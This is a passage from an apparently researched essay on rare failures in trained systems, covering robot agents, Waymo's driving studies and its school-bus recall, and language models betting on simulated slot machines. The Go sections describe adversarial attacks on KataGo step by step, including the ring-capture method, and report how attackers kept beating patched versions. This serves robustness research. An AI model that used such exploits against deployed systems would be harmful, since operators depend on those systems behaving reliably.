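The predictor's success supports this reading, because the method depends on earlier versions having failed in similar ways. If training had created a new way to fail, the earlier versions would have supplied no examples of it. A predictor trained on the ant robot's slow early policies, for example, could not have learned about the damage that comes with speed. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is not enough if an agent's failures look nothing like those of its predecessors. Their search is therefore good at finding old weaknesses that have become rare, but not the new ones expected under the drift argument.

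But when Uesato and colleagues ran each of the 50 versions for 160,000 episodes, they found that reliability fluctuated in the later part of training. Two versions never fell, and the final one was not among the most reliable. For this reason, the search experiment used the most reliable humanoids the predictor could find. A developer who simply kept the last version would probably have had a less reliable one.

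Uesato and colleagues attribute the fluctuation to having too few falls to learn from. At one fall in 110,000 episodes, a training run would contain only two or three falls. The reliability of each new version then depends largely on chance, so it can drop at times without training consistently pushing it down.

The driving agent is more like the ant robot, since both earn more for going faster and get a large penalty for crashing. Training still reduced its crashes, and Uesato and colleagues made them about 20 times rarer by training on tracks with sharper turns than those in the test. A similar remedy worked for the ant robot.

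Whether either agent's failures outweigh its successes depends on the size of the penalty for failing. If an episode without a fall is worth 1, the median humanoid is worth running unless the penalty for a fall is more than about 110,000. Uesato and colleagues do not say how large the penalty is. The case is clearer for a real car, because nobody would accept one that hit a wall on one trip in 1,000.

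### Adding reinforcement learning to human driving data

Developers of self-driving cars can train a policy to imitate recorded human driving, then add reinforcement learning with a penalty for dangerous behaviour. Comparing the policy with and without the added step is a fairly direct test of whether optimization makes rare failures more or less common. Lu, Fu and colleagues ran this comparison at Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, in *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022).

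A driving policy trained only by imitation has few examples to copy in rare situations, and its training doesn't directly penalize collisions. Lu and colleagues therefore trained a policy on a weighted sum of two objectives, using more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco, cut into 10-second segments. One objective rewards choosing the same actions as the human drivers, and the other is an ordinary reinforcement-learning reward for staying safe. Both shape the policy in familiar situations, while the safety reward has most of the influence in unfamiliar ones.

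They found the hard situations with a classifier that predicts whether an existing Waymo planner would crash or nearly crash in a segment. Like DeepMind's predictor, it uses one policy's failures to learn where another is likely to fail. All the methods did best when trained on the hardest 10% of segments.

The policy trained with both imitation and reinforcement learning had at least 38% fewer failures, meaning collisions or leaving the road, than imitation alone on the hardest test segments. Its failure rate also rose less than that of the imitation policies as situations became harder. The policy trained with reinforcement learning alone did worse than the combined one, and it swerved and accelerated abruptly.

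More optimization reduced the rare failures here, the opposite of drift, but the reward made that outcome likely. It is zero unless the car comes within a metre of another vehicle or the edge of the road, and becomes more negative as the car gets closer. The policy can therefore learn from near misses, which are much more common than crashes. The ant robot got no such signal from near misses. The driving reward also gives no credit for speed, so a policy cannot raise its score by taking a risk to arrive sooner. Rewarding progress would test the drift argument better.

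The test was also too small to show very rare failures. The main test set had 10,000 segments, about 28 hours of driving. By the rule of three, a policy that failed once every nine hours could have passed without a failure. The other road users replayed recorded movements and did not react to the car. Lu and colleagues do not describe the software in Waymo's public vehicles, so the results do not show how those cars were trained or how often they fail.

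### Crash rates of robotaxis

Waymo's robotaxis have now driven far enough to provide direct evidence about serious crashes. Waymo reports that they had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares its crashes, regardless of fault, with those of human drivers in the same areas.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
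|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

The first row corresponds to about three serious crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. Even with so few crashes, chance does not explain the gap, because the fleet's true rate could plausibly produce only up to about nine over the same distance.

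The reduction varies by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections than human drivers would have had, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes.

Waymo made this comparison and benefits from it, although it has published the method in peer-reviewed journals. Its crash counts come from reports that companies must file with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), and other researchers can download the data. The human figures come from police reports and exclude freeways. They cover all drivers in the area, including drunk and distracted ones, so they do not show how Waymo compares with a sober, careful driver. Waymo adjusts the human rates for the parts of each city where its cars drive most, but not for the time of day.

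The results have been stable as the distance has grown. Waymo reported 92% fewer serious crashes at about 170 million miles, and Waymo (2026) reported 94% fewer at 220 million. Both figures are cumulative across many software versions, so they could hide a fault that one version introduced.

### Robotaxis that passed stopped school buses

A fault of this kind appeared in autumn 2025. Texas law requires drivers to stop, and remain stopped, for a school bus that is showing its stop signals. In October, NHTSA opened an investigation after media reports that a Waymo car had driven around a stopped school bus (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). In a letter to the company, NHTSA said the car came out of a side street, crossed in front of the bus near students who were getting off, and turned left past the bus's stop arm.

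Waymo explained the cause of a related pattern in a filing to the regulator NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars have a feature that keeps them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking it, and the car drove on while the bus was still showing its signals. The feature already existed, but the behaviour appeared only with the software release of 20 August 2025, which changed how the cars predict what other road users will do.

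Waymo deployed the release widely in mid-September, and its monitoring recorded the first known case on 22 September. Engineers identified the cause in October, and Waymo updated all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. In its December filing, Waymo reported 12 citations and no collisions.

School officials in Austin wrote to Waymo on 20 November about 19 violations, five of which happened after the company had told them the software was fixed, according to The Washington Times. Some of the cars in those five cases may not have had the update yet, since Waymo rolled it out over 12 days.

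Random test driving would have been a slow way to find this fault. The 12 citations came over about seven weeks, which is one per 2.3 million miles if the fleet drove the 4 million miles a week that Waymo later reported. The fleet was probably smaller in 2025, and not every violation led to a citation, so the true rate of violations was probably higher. Even at twice that rate, a 500,000-mile test would have had about a two in three chance of encountering no violation. A search based on the failures of earlier software would also have missed the fault if, as Waymo says, earlier releases did not behave this way. Tests with stopped school buses would have been far more efficient, but only if a developer had thought to run them.

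The update did not end the violations. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that was picking up students. It then sent a remote worker the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker wrongly answered no, and the car drove past the bus. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the US National Transportation Safety Board, adds that five other vehicles passed the bus.

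In November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether the fix had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents occurred after Waymo said it had updated every car. Waymo replied that it had improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

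Other Waymo recalls also concern unusual situations. NHTSA (2026) describes cars that could slow down and then drive into standing water on faster roads. NHTSA also describes cars that could enter closed freeway construction zones and continue at speed. In both cases, Waymo first restricted when or where its cars drive and was still developing a permanent fix. Such restrictions are fixed safety limits, like a speed limiter for the ant robot.

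### The school-bus violations and the four tests

The evidence that optimization produced the violations is weak. In its filing, Waymo attributes them to a conflict between a feature that engineers designed and a new prediction method. The new method may well have been learned from data, but nothing in the filing suggests that training rewarded the cars for passing buses. In the January case, the immediate cause was a person's mistake.

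The violations didn't show up in the crash rates, because none of them had caused a crash. A fleet could have the same 95% reduction in serious crashes whether it passed stopped buses every week or never did. But Austin's school buses carry cameras that record passing cars, and Waymo's own monitoring caught a case within days of the wide release.

It is hard to say whether the exposure grew. It began suddenly, with one release. Most incidents came after the fix, but about a year passed between the fix and NHTSA's announcement, compared with about two months between the wide release and the fix. At a constant weekly rate, more than 80% of violations would have come after the fix. Waymo's fleet may also have met more buses as it expanded. A fair measure would divide violations by the number of stopped buses the cars met, before and after the update.

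The fleet as a whole does not fail the test of harm, because its cars have far fewer serious crashes than human drivers. Passing a stopped school bus is still a bad trade, because it puts a child at risk to save a few seconds. The lack of collisions is only weak reassurance. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, 19 violations without a collision are compatible with a collision chance of up to about 15% per violation. The real chance is probably much lower, because the cars' sensors still detect pedestrians while passing a bus, but sensors do not prevent every collision. NHTSA (2026) reports that in January 2026 a Waymo car struck a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries.

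## Superhuman Go programs that lose to an unusual pattern

A robotaxi encounters stopped school buses by chance, but an opponent who knows how to trigger a game-playing program's weakness can do so in every game. The best-documented example comes from Go.

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on the points of a 19-by-19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. The empty points next to a group of connected stones are the group's liberties. A player who fills the last liberty of an enemy group captures the whole group.

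KataGo, an open-source program that David Wu published in 2019, plays Go far better than any human. For each position, its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search uses the network to explore possible continuations before choosing a move. KataGo learns by playing against itself. Training adjusts the network to suggest the moves that the search chose and to predict who won, and the improved network plays the next games.

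Self-play teaches the network about the positions that its own games produce. Suppose it wrongly rates a certain kind of group as safe. When two copies play each other, White will not defend such a group and Black will not attack it, because both rely on the same estimate. The game never tests the estimate, so training does not correct it. The hot stove effect similarly leaves wrong estimates uncorrected. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) also identifies self-play as a likely cause, because an opponent with identical strength and reasoning may discourage exploration.

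### An opponent trained to beat one program

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, looked for such gaps by training a second program solely to beat KataGo. This attacker played against a frozen KataGo and was trained only on the attacker's own moves. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could query that network on any position but could not see the network's weights.

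The attacker started as a small, random network that would have lost every game against a strong KataGo, so it first played an early, weak version and moved on to a stronger one each time it won often enough. The final stages increased the amount of search KataGo could use.

The first attacker won by getting KataGo, playing without search, to pass too early. A game ends when both players pass in a row, and KataGo passed before it had cleared the attacker's stones from its own territory, so it lost that territory under the computer rules. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5% after its last move, but it won only three.

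Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stops KataGo from passing too early, which defeated this attacker completely. They trained a new attacker against the patched program, and it found a different weakness. Its training took about a million games, compared with about 57 million for KataGo, and roughly 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

### The ring that KataGo thinks is safe

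The attack on a typical board goes as follows:

1. The attacker places a small group that looks dead in one part of the board.
2. KataGo surrounds it, and its surrounding stones join up into a ring.
3. The attacker slowly surrounds the ring from outside, while KataGo builds a large lead elsewhere.
4. The attacker closes in and captures the ring, which decides the game.

In one game that Wang and colleagues analysed, KataGo had until move 189 to save the ring, using a move that a player with a few months' experience might find. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of a game, often until one move before the capture.

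Wu hypothesizes that the network passes information about liberties from stone to stone and cannot detect when it has gone all the way round a ring, so it counts the same liberties several times. Wang and colleagues found some support for the idea that the ring itself matters. When they changed one or two stones to break a ring while leaving the state of the game almost the same, many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently.

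More search helped KataGo, but not enough to stop the attacker from winning. The table shows how often the attacker beat the strongest KataGo network of mid-2022. A "visit" is roughly one position that the search examines. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is superhuman above 128 visits per move.

| KataGo's search per move | Games | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | 1,000 | 97.3% |
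| 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |

The last figure comes from only 50 games, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 84%. On high-end consumer hardware, 10 million visits take more than an hour per move, so this amount of search is not a practical defence. The attacker also adapted to deeper search. KataGo's decisive mistake came about eight moves before the capture when it used 10 million visits, compared with about six when it used much less search. In five positions from games that KataGo had lost with 1 million visits, it still chose a losing move with a billion visits.

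The attacker itself plays badly. A novice beat it twice, by 36.5 and 65.5 points, according to *Human games*. After more than 2,300 public games on a Go server, it ranked at about beginner level. KataGo beats professionals but loses to this attacker, so a rating from ordinary games can't show KataGo's weakness.

People can also use the method. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, studied the attacker's games and then won 14 of 15 against the top-ranked KataGo program on the same server. Engadget's *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot* reported that he had no computer help during play. He also won after giving the program nine free stones at the start, though a human professional with that advantage would almost never lose. He used the same method to beat Leela Zero, another superhuman program.

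### Attempts to remove the weakness

In December 2022, Wu began starting 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from ring positions he had chosen by hand, a share that later grew to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023, the original attacker won only 5.9% of its games against KataGo without search and none of 400 against KataGo with search.

Wang and colleagues then continued training the attacker against the defended program, and it began to win again by capturing slightly different rings. Tseng and colleagues repeated the exercise on later versions. The table gives the results for the attackers that use rings, with compute as a share of what KataGo's own training used. (The first attacker's share is lower than Wang and colleagues' 14% because Tseng and colleagues estimate that KataGo used more.)

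| KataGo version | Training on ring positions | Attacker's wins at 4,096 visits | Attacker's wins with more search | Attacker's compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | None | 97% | 72% (10 million) | 10% |
| May 2023 | 5 months | 47% | 17.5% (100,000) | 13% |
| December 2023 | 1 year | 65% | 27% (65,536) | 13% |
| May 2024 | 1.4 years | 75% | 56% (65,536) | 9% |

Tseng and colleagues also found a second weakness in the December 2023 version. The attacker sets up a position in which KataGo gives away two stones for no benefit, and a rule against repeating an earlier position then stops KataGo from recapturing. This "gift" attack won 91% of games at 512 visits, but it worked less well against deeper search. Wu added positions from both new attacks to KataGo's training. By May 2024, the gift attack won none of 200 games, and the December ring attack's win rate had fallen from 65% to 3%.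 A new ring attacker still won most of its games.

Tseng and colleagues tried a more thorough defence over nine rounds. In each round, they trained KataGo against the latest attacker in 18% of its games, then trained a new attacker against the updated KataGo. The final version beat every attacker from the earlier rounds, but the ninth-round attacker beat it 42% of the time at 65,536 visits. A separately trained attacker, which used less than 5% as much compute as the defended program, won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096.

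This defence also made the program weaker in ordinary play. The defended version lost 66% of its games against the undefended 2022 network it had started from, when both used 4,096 visits.

Tseng and colleagues then tested whether the network's design caused the weakness. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, and this could explain why it loses track of a large ring. They trained a new program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The original attacker, which had never played this program, won 2.5% of games at 512 visits. After further training, the attacker won 78% at 65,536 visits. Convolution is therefore unlikely to be the cause, although a much deeper transformer might do better. Tseng and colleagues also cite work on a hybrid of the two designs that was more robust to ring positions but still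 vulnerable.

A hand-written fix can add a new weakness. The rule against early passing sometimes forced KataGo to play in a corner where passing was correct because any move would lose stones. Another attacker learned to set up such corners and beat the patched program, but lost to the unpatched one.

### Did the weakness grow as KataGo improved?

The rise from 47% to 75% across the last three rows of the table may not mean that the weakness grew, because the attackers also differ. Wang and colleagues' training crashed twice in 2023, and they stopped it for a conference deadline while the attacker was still improving. Each win rate is a minimum estimate of the weakness, because a better attacker might have won more often.

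A fairer check is to run a new attack on old versions. The attacker trained on the May 2024 version also beat earlier networks of the same design, so they already had the flaw it exploited. Wu found that older networks also misjudged the gift positions. The gift attacker did worse against some of these networks, probably because it had specialized in the December 2023 version.

Training before the defences began also left the weakness in place. The attacker trained against the mid-2022 network won all 50 games at 200 visits against a larger network from December 2022 that it had not trained against. Some cruder weaknesses shrank with training. Playing without search, an early but already strong version lost every game to an attacker that placed stones at random, but random moves did much worse against the mid-2022 version.

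One finding fits the drift argument. As the attacker got better at beating strong versions of KataGo, it began to lose more often to a very early, weak one. Based on a small sample of games, Wang and colleagues suggest that the weak version made many unnecessary defensive moves, some of which happened to save the threatened group. A defensive move gives up a chance to gain points elsewhere. Self-play may have taught stronger versions to skip such moves, because their usual opponent never exploited the weakness this left. But the early version was not safe, since an attacker trained against it had quickly learned to beat it by other means.

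The evidence therefore suggests that the flaw stayed roughly constant as KataGo grew stronger at ordinary Go, and that targeted training made it narrower and harder to exploit. Tseng and colleagues did not test the larger KataGo networks released from May 2024 onward, so this may not hold for the newest versions.

### A rare event that someone can choose

Ring-shaped groups are very uncommon in normal play, but CHAI's *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failures Modes* notes that a simple strategy can reliably create them. Their frequency therefore depends on who is playing, and a count from past games is a poor guide to future games once the method is public.

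Suppose KataGo loses one game in 10,000 to this flaw against opponents who don't know about it, and 97% of games against those who do. If one opponent in 1,000 knows the method, informed opponents cause about ten times as many of these losses as all the others. They can also choose to play more often, or only when money is at stake. Unlike earthquakes, these losses become more likely when people learn that they can profit from them.

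The rule of three and importance sampling worked for the humanoid and driving agents, but they don't apply here because the opponent chooses the position, which leaves no fixed probability to estimate. Tseng and colleagues measure how much compute it takes to train an attacker that wins reliably. KataGo did poorly by this measure, since attackers needed only a small fraction of the compute used to train KataGo.

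### KataGo and the four tests

It is unclear whether the programs learned this flaw during training. An untrained network misjudges nearly every position, so misjudging rings may be a mistake that self-play never corrected, like the humanoid's remaining falls. The lost habit of unnecessary defence suggests that training may also have contributed, but this evidence comes from only a few games, and nobody has tested the idea directly.

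The flaw was better hidden than any other exposure so far. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo for about three years, but Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited the flaw before them. KataGo's own estimate of its chances of winning gave no warning either.

There is no good evidence that the flaw grew with more training. It persisted through several rounds of defence, but the forms that remained were already present in earlier versions of the programs.

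How much harm the flaw does depends on the opponent. Losing by 200 points counts the same as losing by half a point, so the flaw does little harm if such positions come up only by chance. But a player who knows the method can make KataGo lose most of its games. For use against ordinary opponents, KataGo's developers could reasonably prefer the undefended 2022 network to the version from the nine-round defence, which was weaker at normal Go and still lost to new attackers.

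## Language models in gambling and choice experiments

Researchers found KataGo's weakness by training an opponent to look for it. Risky behaviour is easier to study in a language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text and then follows written instructions. A researcher can describe a bet in words, let the model choose, and repeat this thousands of times. Most of these experiments change the instructions, not the model, so they mainly test prompts. Only a few compare a model before and after further training, which is the comparison that could show drift.

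### A slot machine that loses money

Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, had six language models play a simulated slot machine. The figures here come from the 2026 version of the paper. Each game began with $100, and in each round the model could bet or stop. A bet won 30% of the time and paid three times the stake, so each dollar bet returned 90 cents on average, and the best decision was not to play.

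Every bet was $10 under the fixed rule, but the model could bet any amount from $5 to $100 under the variable rule. Lee and colleagues combined each rule with 32 versions of the prompt, built from five optional additions: an instruction to set a target, an instruction to maximize the reward, a hint that the machine might hide a pattern, the size of the payout, and the chance of winning. Each model played 1,600 games under each rule.

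| Model | Bankrupt, fixed bets | Bankrupt, variable bets | Total bet per game, variable | Average loss per game, variable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 21.3% | $128 | $11 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 6.3% | $82 | $7 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 3.1% | 48.1% | $177 | $27 |
| Claude-3.5-Haiku | 0% | 20.5% | $483 | $52 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.4% | 72.3% | $570 | $60 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0% | 5.4% | $182 | $17 |

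Every model went bankrupt more often when it chose its own bets. For every model except Gemini, the average loss was close to a tenth of the total bet, as the machine's odds imply. The models that lost most were mainly those that bet most in total.

The models also tended to raise their bets after losing. Under the variable rule, they bet a 58% larger share of their balance on average after one loss. Under the fixed rule the share rose by 10%, because $10 is a larger share of $90 than of $100. The 58% figure overstates the tendency, because the measure counts any fall in the share as no change, so even a model that varied its bets at random would show a rise. Lee and colleagues liken the pattern to loss chasing in human gamblers. They use "addiction-like" only for the behaviour and do not claim that a model feels a craving.

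### The freedom to bet again

The two rules differ in how much a model can bet as well as in who decides the amount. A single $100 bet can ruin a player at once, while a run of $10 bets takes a long time to do so. Lee and colleagues therefore ran a control with GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash in which both rules had the same maximum bet. The model always bet the maximum under the fixed rule and could bet any amount up to it under the variable rule. The table averages the three models, with 50 games per model in each cell.

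| Maximum bet | Bankrupt, fixed bets | Bankrupt, variable bets |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | 2.7% | 10.0% |
| $30 | 4.7% | 42.0% |
| $50 | 33.3% | 55.3% |
| $70 | 7.3% | 52.7% |

The variable rule led to more bankruptcies at every maximum bet, although the models bet less per round. With a maximum of $70, Gemini bet about $48 a round under the variable rule and went bankrupt in 62% of games. Under the fixed rule, it bet about $65 a round and went bankrupt in 20%. It also played about twice as many rounds when it could choose how much to bet.

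These results come from the prompt with all five additions. With the plain prompt, two of the three models never went bankrupt under either rule. Across both prompts, the variable rule did worse in 14 of 24 comparisons, the same in 8 and better in 2.

A further experiment with LLaMA-3.1-8B added one freedom at a time:

| Betting rule | Bankrupt | Average bet | Bet again after first loss | Average rounds |
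|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every bet is $70 | 2% | $67.80 | 18% | 1.0 |
| Model picks one bet size, up to $70, and keeps it | 5% | $36.60 | 45% | 1.9 |
| Model picks a new bet each round, up to $70 | 85% | $30.90 | 100% | 15.9 |
| Model picks a new bet each round, up to $100 | 80% | $31.10 | 100% | 15.1 |

Bankruptcies rose sharply only when the model could change its bet after a loss. It then placed smaller bets, but many more of them. Sixteen bets of $31 add up to almost $500 wagered in a game that began with $100.

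Lee and colleagues conclude that the risk comes from the choice of stake after a loss. But the experiment does not separate the freedom to raise a bet from the freedom to lower it. A model that has lost a $70 bet under the first rule must risk its last $30 or quit, and LLaMA usually quit. A model that can bet $5 instead can keep playing for little money, and in a losing game continued play eventually bankrupts it.

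### Prompts that set a goal

In a separate investment task, the same six models could leave with their money or choose among three gambles that all lost money on average. In the version for LLaMA and Gemma, the gambles offered a 50% chance of 1.8 times the stake, a 25% chance of 3.6 times, or a 10% chance of 9 times. Each returns an average of 90 cents on the dollar, so a model that moves from the first to the third takes more risk for the same expected loss.

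When the prompt told the model to set its own target, bankruptcy rose from about 19% to 36%. Telling it to maximize the reward made no difference. Setting its own target also raised the riskiest gamble's share of choices from 26–32% to 38–42%. The effect varied widely between models. GPT-4o-mini's bankruptcy rate rose from 16.1% to 49.5%, while Gemma's rose only from 10.6% to 10.9%.

The GPT models' choices of gamble are less reliable than their bankruptcy rates suggest. Many of their replies hit the length limit before giving a decision, and the scoring program then recorded the last option mentioned as the choice. In replies that gave a decision, the riskiest gamble made up 5.5% of choices with the plain prompt and 19.6% with the goal prompt, far below its share in the GPT models' full data. The goal prompt still raised that share both in these replies and in the full data.

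Freedom to choose the bet size had less effect here than on the slot machine, and mostly made games longer. The maximum bet had the strongest influence. With fixed bets, raising it from $10 to $70 increased the bankruptcy rate from 5.8% to 46.5%.

A target can cause ruin even if the model is otherwise careful. A model that sticks to a target above its balance stops only when it reaches the target or runs out of money. Because every gamble loses money on average, the average final balance cannot exceed the starting $100. The chance of reaching a target of T dollars is therefore at most 100/T, so a target of $200 leads to ruin at least half the time. In one game, GPT-4o-mini had $200 and set a new target of at least $500. If it stuck to that target, its chance of ruin was at least 60%.

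Models often raised their targets during play. By a broad count, they did so in 48% to 50% of games with the goal prompt and 11% to 17% without it. A stricter count, which includes only targets the model stated outright, gives 25% to 37% with the prompt and almost none without it.

### The shape of these bets

A bet on this slot machine is skewed in the opposite direction from the strategy in the worked example. It loses the stake 70% of the time and gains twice the stake 30% of the time, for a skewness of +0.87. The gamble with a 10% chance of nine times the stake has a skewness of +2.67. A model that chooses it accepts a likely loss for a small chance of a large gain, whereas Lo's invented fund made regular gains and risked a rare large loss.

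A whole game can still have negative skew, depending on when the model stops. A player who starts with $100 and always stops at $110 will usually win $10, but will lose everything at least 9% of the time. GPT-4o-mini's slot-machine games looked a little like this under the variable rule. It lost its $100 in 21% of games, but its average loss over all games was only $11, so it gained about $13 on average in the rest. LLaMA's games showed the reverse pattern, with a total loss in 72% and an average gain of about $46 in the rest. A total loss in one game out of five is not rare, though, and a developer would probably see one within a dozen test games.

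### How much depends on the wording

Lee and colleagues also told models that the game had a negative expected value and that stopping at once was the best choice. With a maximum bet of $70 and the variable rule, this cut the bankruptcy rate from 82% to 47% for LLaMA, from 32% to 2% for Gemini and from 15% to 0% for Gemma. Stating only the payout and the chance of winning helped much less: among prompts with the same number of additions, those that gave both figures had bankruptcy rates about 5 to 8 percentage points lower than those that did not.

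Dubedy (2026), in *Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models*, found an even larger effect of wording with GPT-4.1. The model played a slot machine for an average of 1.1 rounds in the role of a rich person and 37.4 rounds in the role of a poor one. But the rich role came with an instruction to preserve wealth and the poor one with an instruction to take calculated risks, so the model was largely doing what it was told. The poor player's bets averaged 13.5% of its starting balance, compared with 4.5% for a middle-income player. Its estimate of the risk hardly changed over 50 rounds.

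The gambling experiments clearly pass only one of the four tests, harm, because every bet on Lee and colleagues' machine lost money on average. They do not show that the models learned to take risks, because the weights (the numbers that training adjusts) were the same under every rule and prompt. LLaMA bet a rising share of its balance as a game went on, but the rise ended with the game. Part of the rise occurred because the same bet is a larger share of a shrinking balance.

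The models lost about 70% of rounds, so the risk was not hidden either. Lee and colleagues tried to predict Gemma's betting from its internal activations, the numbers a network computes as it reads the prompt. After allowing for the balance and the round number, the activations explained about 17% of the variation in how much of its balance Gemma bet. The game log explained 14%, and the two together explained 20%. Monitoring a model's internal state could therefore add something to reading the log, but not much in this case.

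They also found a pattern in the activations that affected the bets. It was the difference between rounds with unusually large and unusually small bets. Removing this pattern lowered the share of the balance that the model bet by 3.7 percentage points for Gemma and 5.2 for LLaMA. The pattern that best predicted betting had no such effect, so a pattern that helps predict betting may not help reduce it.

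The six models are several generations old, and most were small and cheap when they came out, so their bankruptcy rates are a poor guide to how current models would behave.

### Learning the odds from past results

Horowitz and Plonsky (2025), in *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, tested how GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash learn from experience when, as in most real decisions, nobody states the odds. The models chose between two options 100 times and saw what both had paid after each choice. One option always paid 0, and the other was risky. The table shows how often the models and human participants chose the risky option. Each range covers two ways of presenting the history, as an ordinary chat and as a full list of past results in every prompt.

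| Risky option | Average payoff | Gemini 1.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gains 1 (90%) or loses 10 (10%) | −0.1 | 74–85% | 82–90% | 71% |
| Loses 1 (90%) or gains 10 (10%) | +0.1 | 14–16% | 33–49% | 28% |

The first task is structured like the strategy in the worked example, and the models chose the losing option most of the time. In the second task, they mostly avoided a worthwhile option. Both results fit a tendency to give rare events too little weight, as ordinary training did with the ant robot and Half Cheetah.

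Sampling error explains part of the first result. The risky payoff has a standard deviation of 3.3, so the average of 100 results typically misses the true value of −0.1 by about 0.33. After 100 rounds, a learner that tracked the average perfectly would still rate the risky option above zero about 45% of the time, well below the 74% to 90% rate at which the models chose it.

The rest seems to come from a very short memory. In the first task, 81% to 98% of the models' choices matched a rule that picks whichever option paid more in the previous round, while only 43% to 56% matched a rule that picks the option with the higher average payoff so far. After a loss of 10, the models avoided the risky option for one round and then mostly went back to it. People reacted more slowly, and their sensitivity to a rare event rose again over later rounds.

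GPT-4o mini's results in the second task follow from a slightly different rule, repeating a choice after a gain and switching otherwise. In the chat format, 92% of its choices fitted this rule. The safe option never produces a gain, so a player following the rule keeps switching and chooses the risky option about half the time, close to the 49% that Horowitz and Plonsky observed.

A short memory would do more damage if the loss were rarer. In the worked example, where the bet has a 1% chance of losing 150, an agent that follows the previous round's result would take the bet in 99 rounds out of 100. It would never learn to stop, whereas a learner that keeps running averages eventually does. The hot stove effect would not protect the agent, because it sees the payoffs of both options.

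This is the closest match to hidden tail exposure among the language-model experiments, but the loss of 10 occurred about ten times in 100 rounds, so the models had plenty of chances to notice it. The harm was small, about 7 to 9 points over 100 rounds. The results don't suggest that the preference grew with experience, since the models returned to their earlier behaviour soon after each loss. Horowitz and Plonsky did not change the models' weights, so the experiment cannot show which part of training produced the short memory.

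### Reasoning models do better

The choices of newer models that work through a problem before answering depend less on how the models learn the odds. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave 20 models and 360 people the same choices between pairs of gambles. The models' prompts either stated the odds, such as a 70% chance of $100, or showed 20 or 100 past results. Unlike Horowitz and Plonsky's models, these made a single choice after reading all the results.

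The leading models fell into two groups. Across all the choices, the answers of the reasoning models (GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) correlated at 0.86 to 1 with those of an agent that always picks the option with the higher expected payoff. The correlation was below 0.5 for the conversational models and 0.14 for people.

Ge and colleagues also fitted a standard model of human choice to each set of answers. One of its parameters measures decisiveness, or how reliably the chooser picks the option that has the higher value under the fitted model. It ranges from near 0, meaning random choice, to a ceiling of 1,000. The table gives the values for gambles over gains.

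| Chooser | Type | Stated odds | Past results |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Reasoning | 1,000 | 460 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning | 832 | 1,000 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Reasoning | 815 | 147 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Conversational | 221 | 4.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | Conversational | 205 | 0.01 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | Conversational | 181 | 11 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Conversational | 27 | 2.6 |
| People | | 96 | 7 |

The conversational models became far less consistent when they had to infer the odds from past results. The reasoning models stayed much more consistent, although Gemini 2.5 Pro's consistency value fell sharply. Ge and colleagues warn that the fits can be unstable, so the exact numbers are less certain than the contrast between the two groups. The gap was also large for nearly all the open models, including those trained to reason, though the larger ones stayed closer to the payoff-maximizing agent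 than the smaller ones.

For the conversational models that saw past results, the fitted probability weights ranged from 0.72 to 0.98, where 1 means no distortion and lower values mean too much weight on small probabilities. These results do not confirm that language models give rare events too little weight. The fits were loose, and the experiment used only three basic pairs of gambles. Language models' treatment of rare events probably depends on the model and on whether it makes one choice or a hundred.

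Good reasoning also can't recover a loss that is missing from the record. If a loss has a 1% chance of occurring each time, a history of 20 results will leave it out 82% of the time. A model that calculates the average payoff perfectly from a history without the loss would choose the strategy in the worked example, and would do so more reliably than a model that answers at random. Reasoning helps when the rare loss is on record and the model would otherwise ignore it.

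### Risk-taking before and after training

Training a model to follow ethical rules seems to make it more cautious. In *How Ethical Should AI Be?*, Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2024) fine-tuned (further trained) a version of the open model Mistral to make it harmless, helpful and honest. They used about 180 questions, each with a good and a bad answer, and kept a quarter of the questions for testing.

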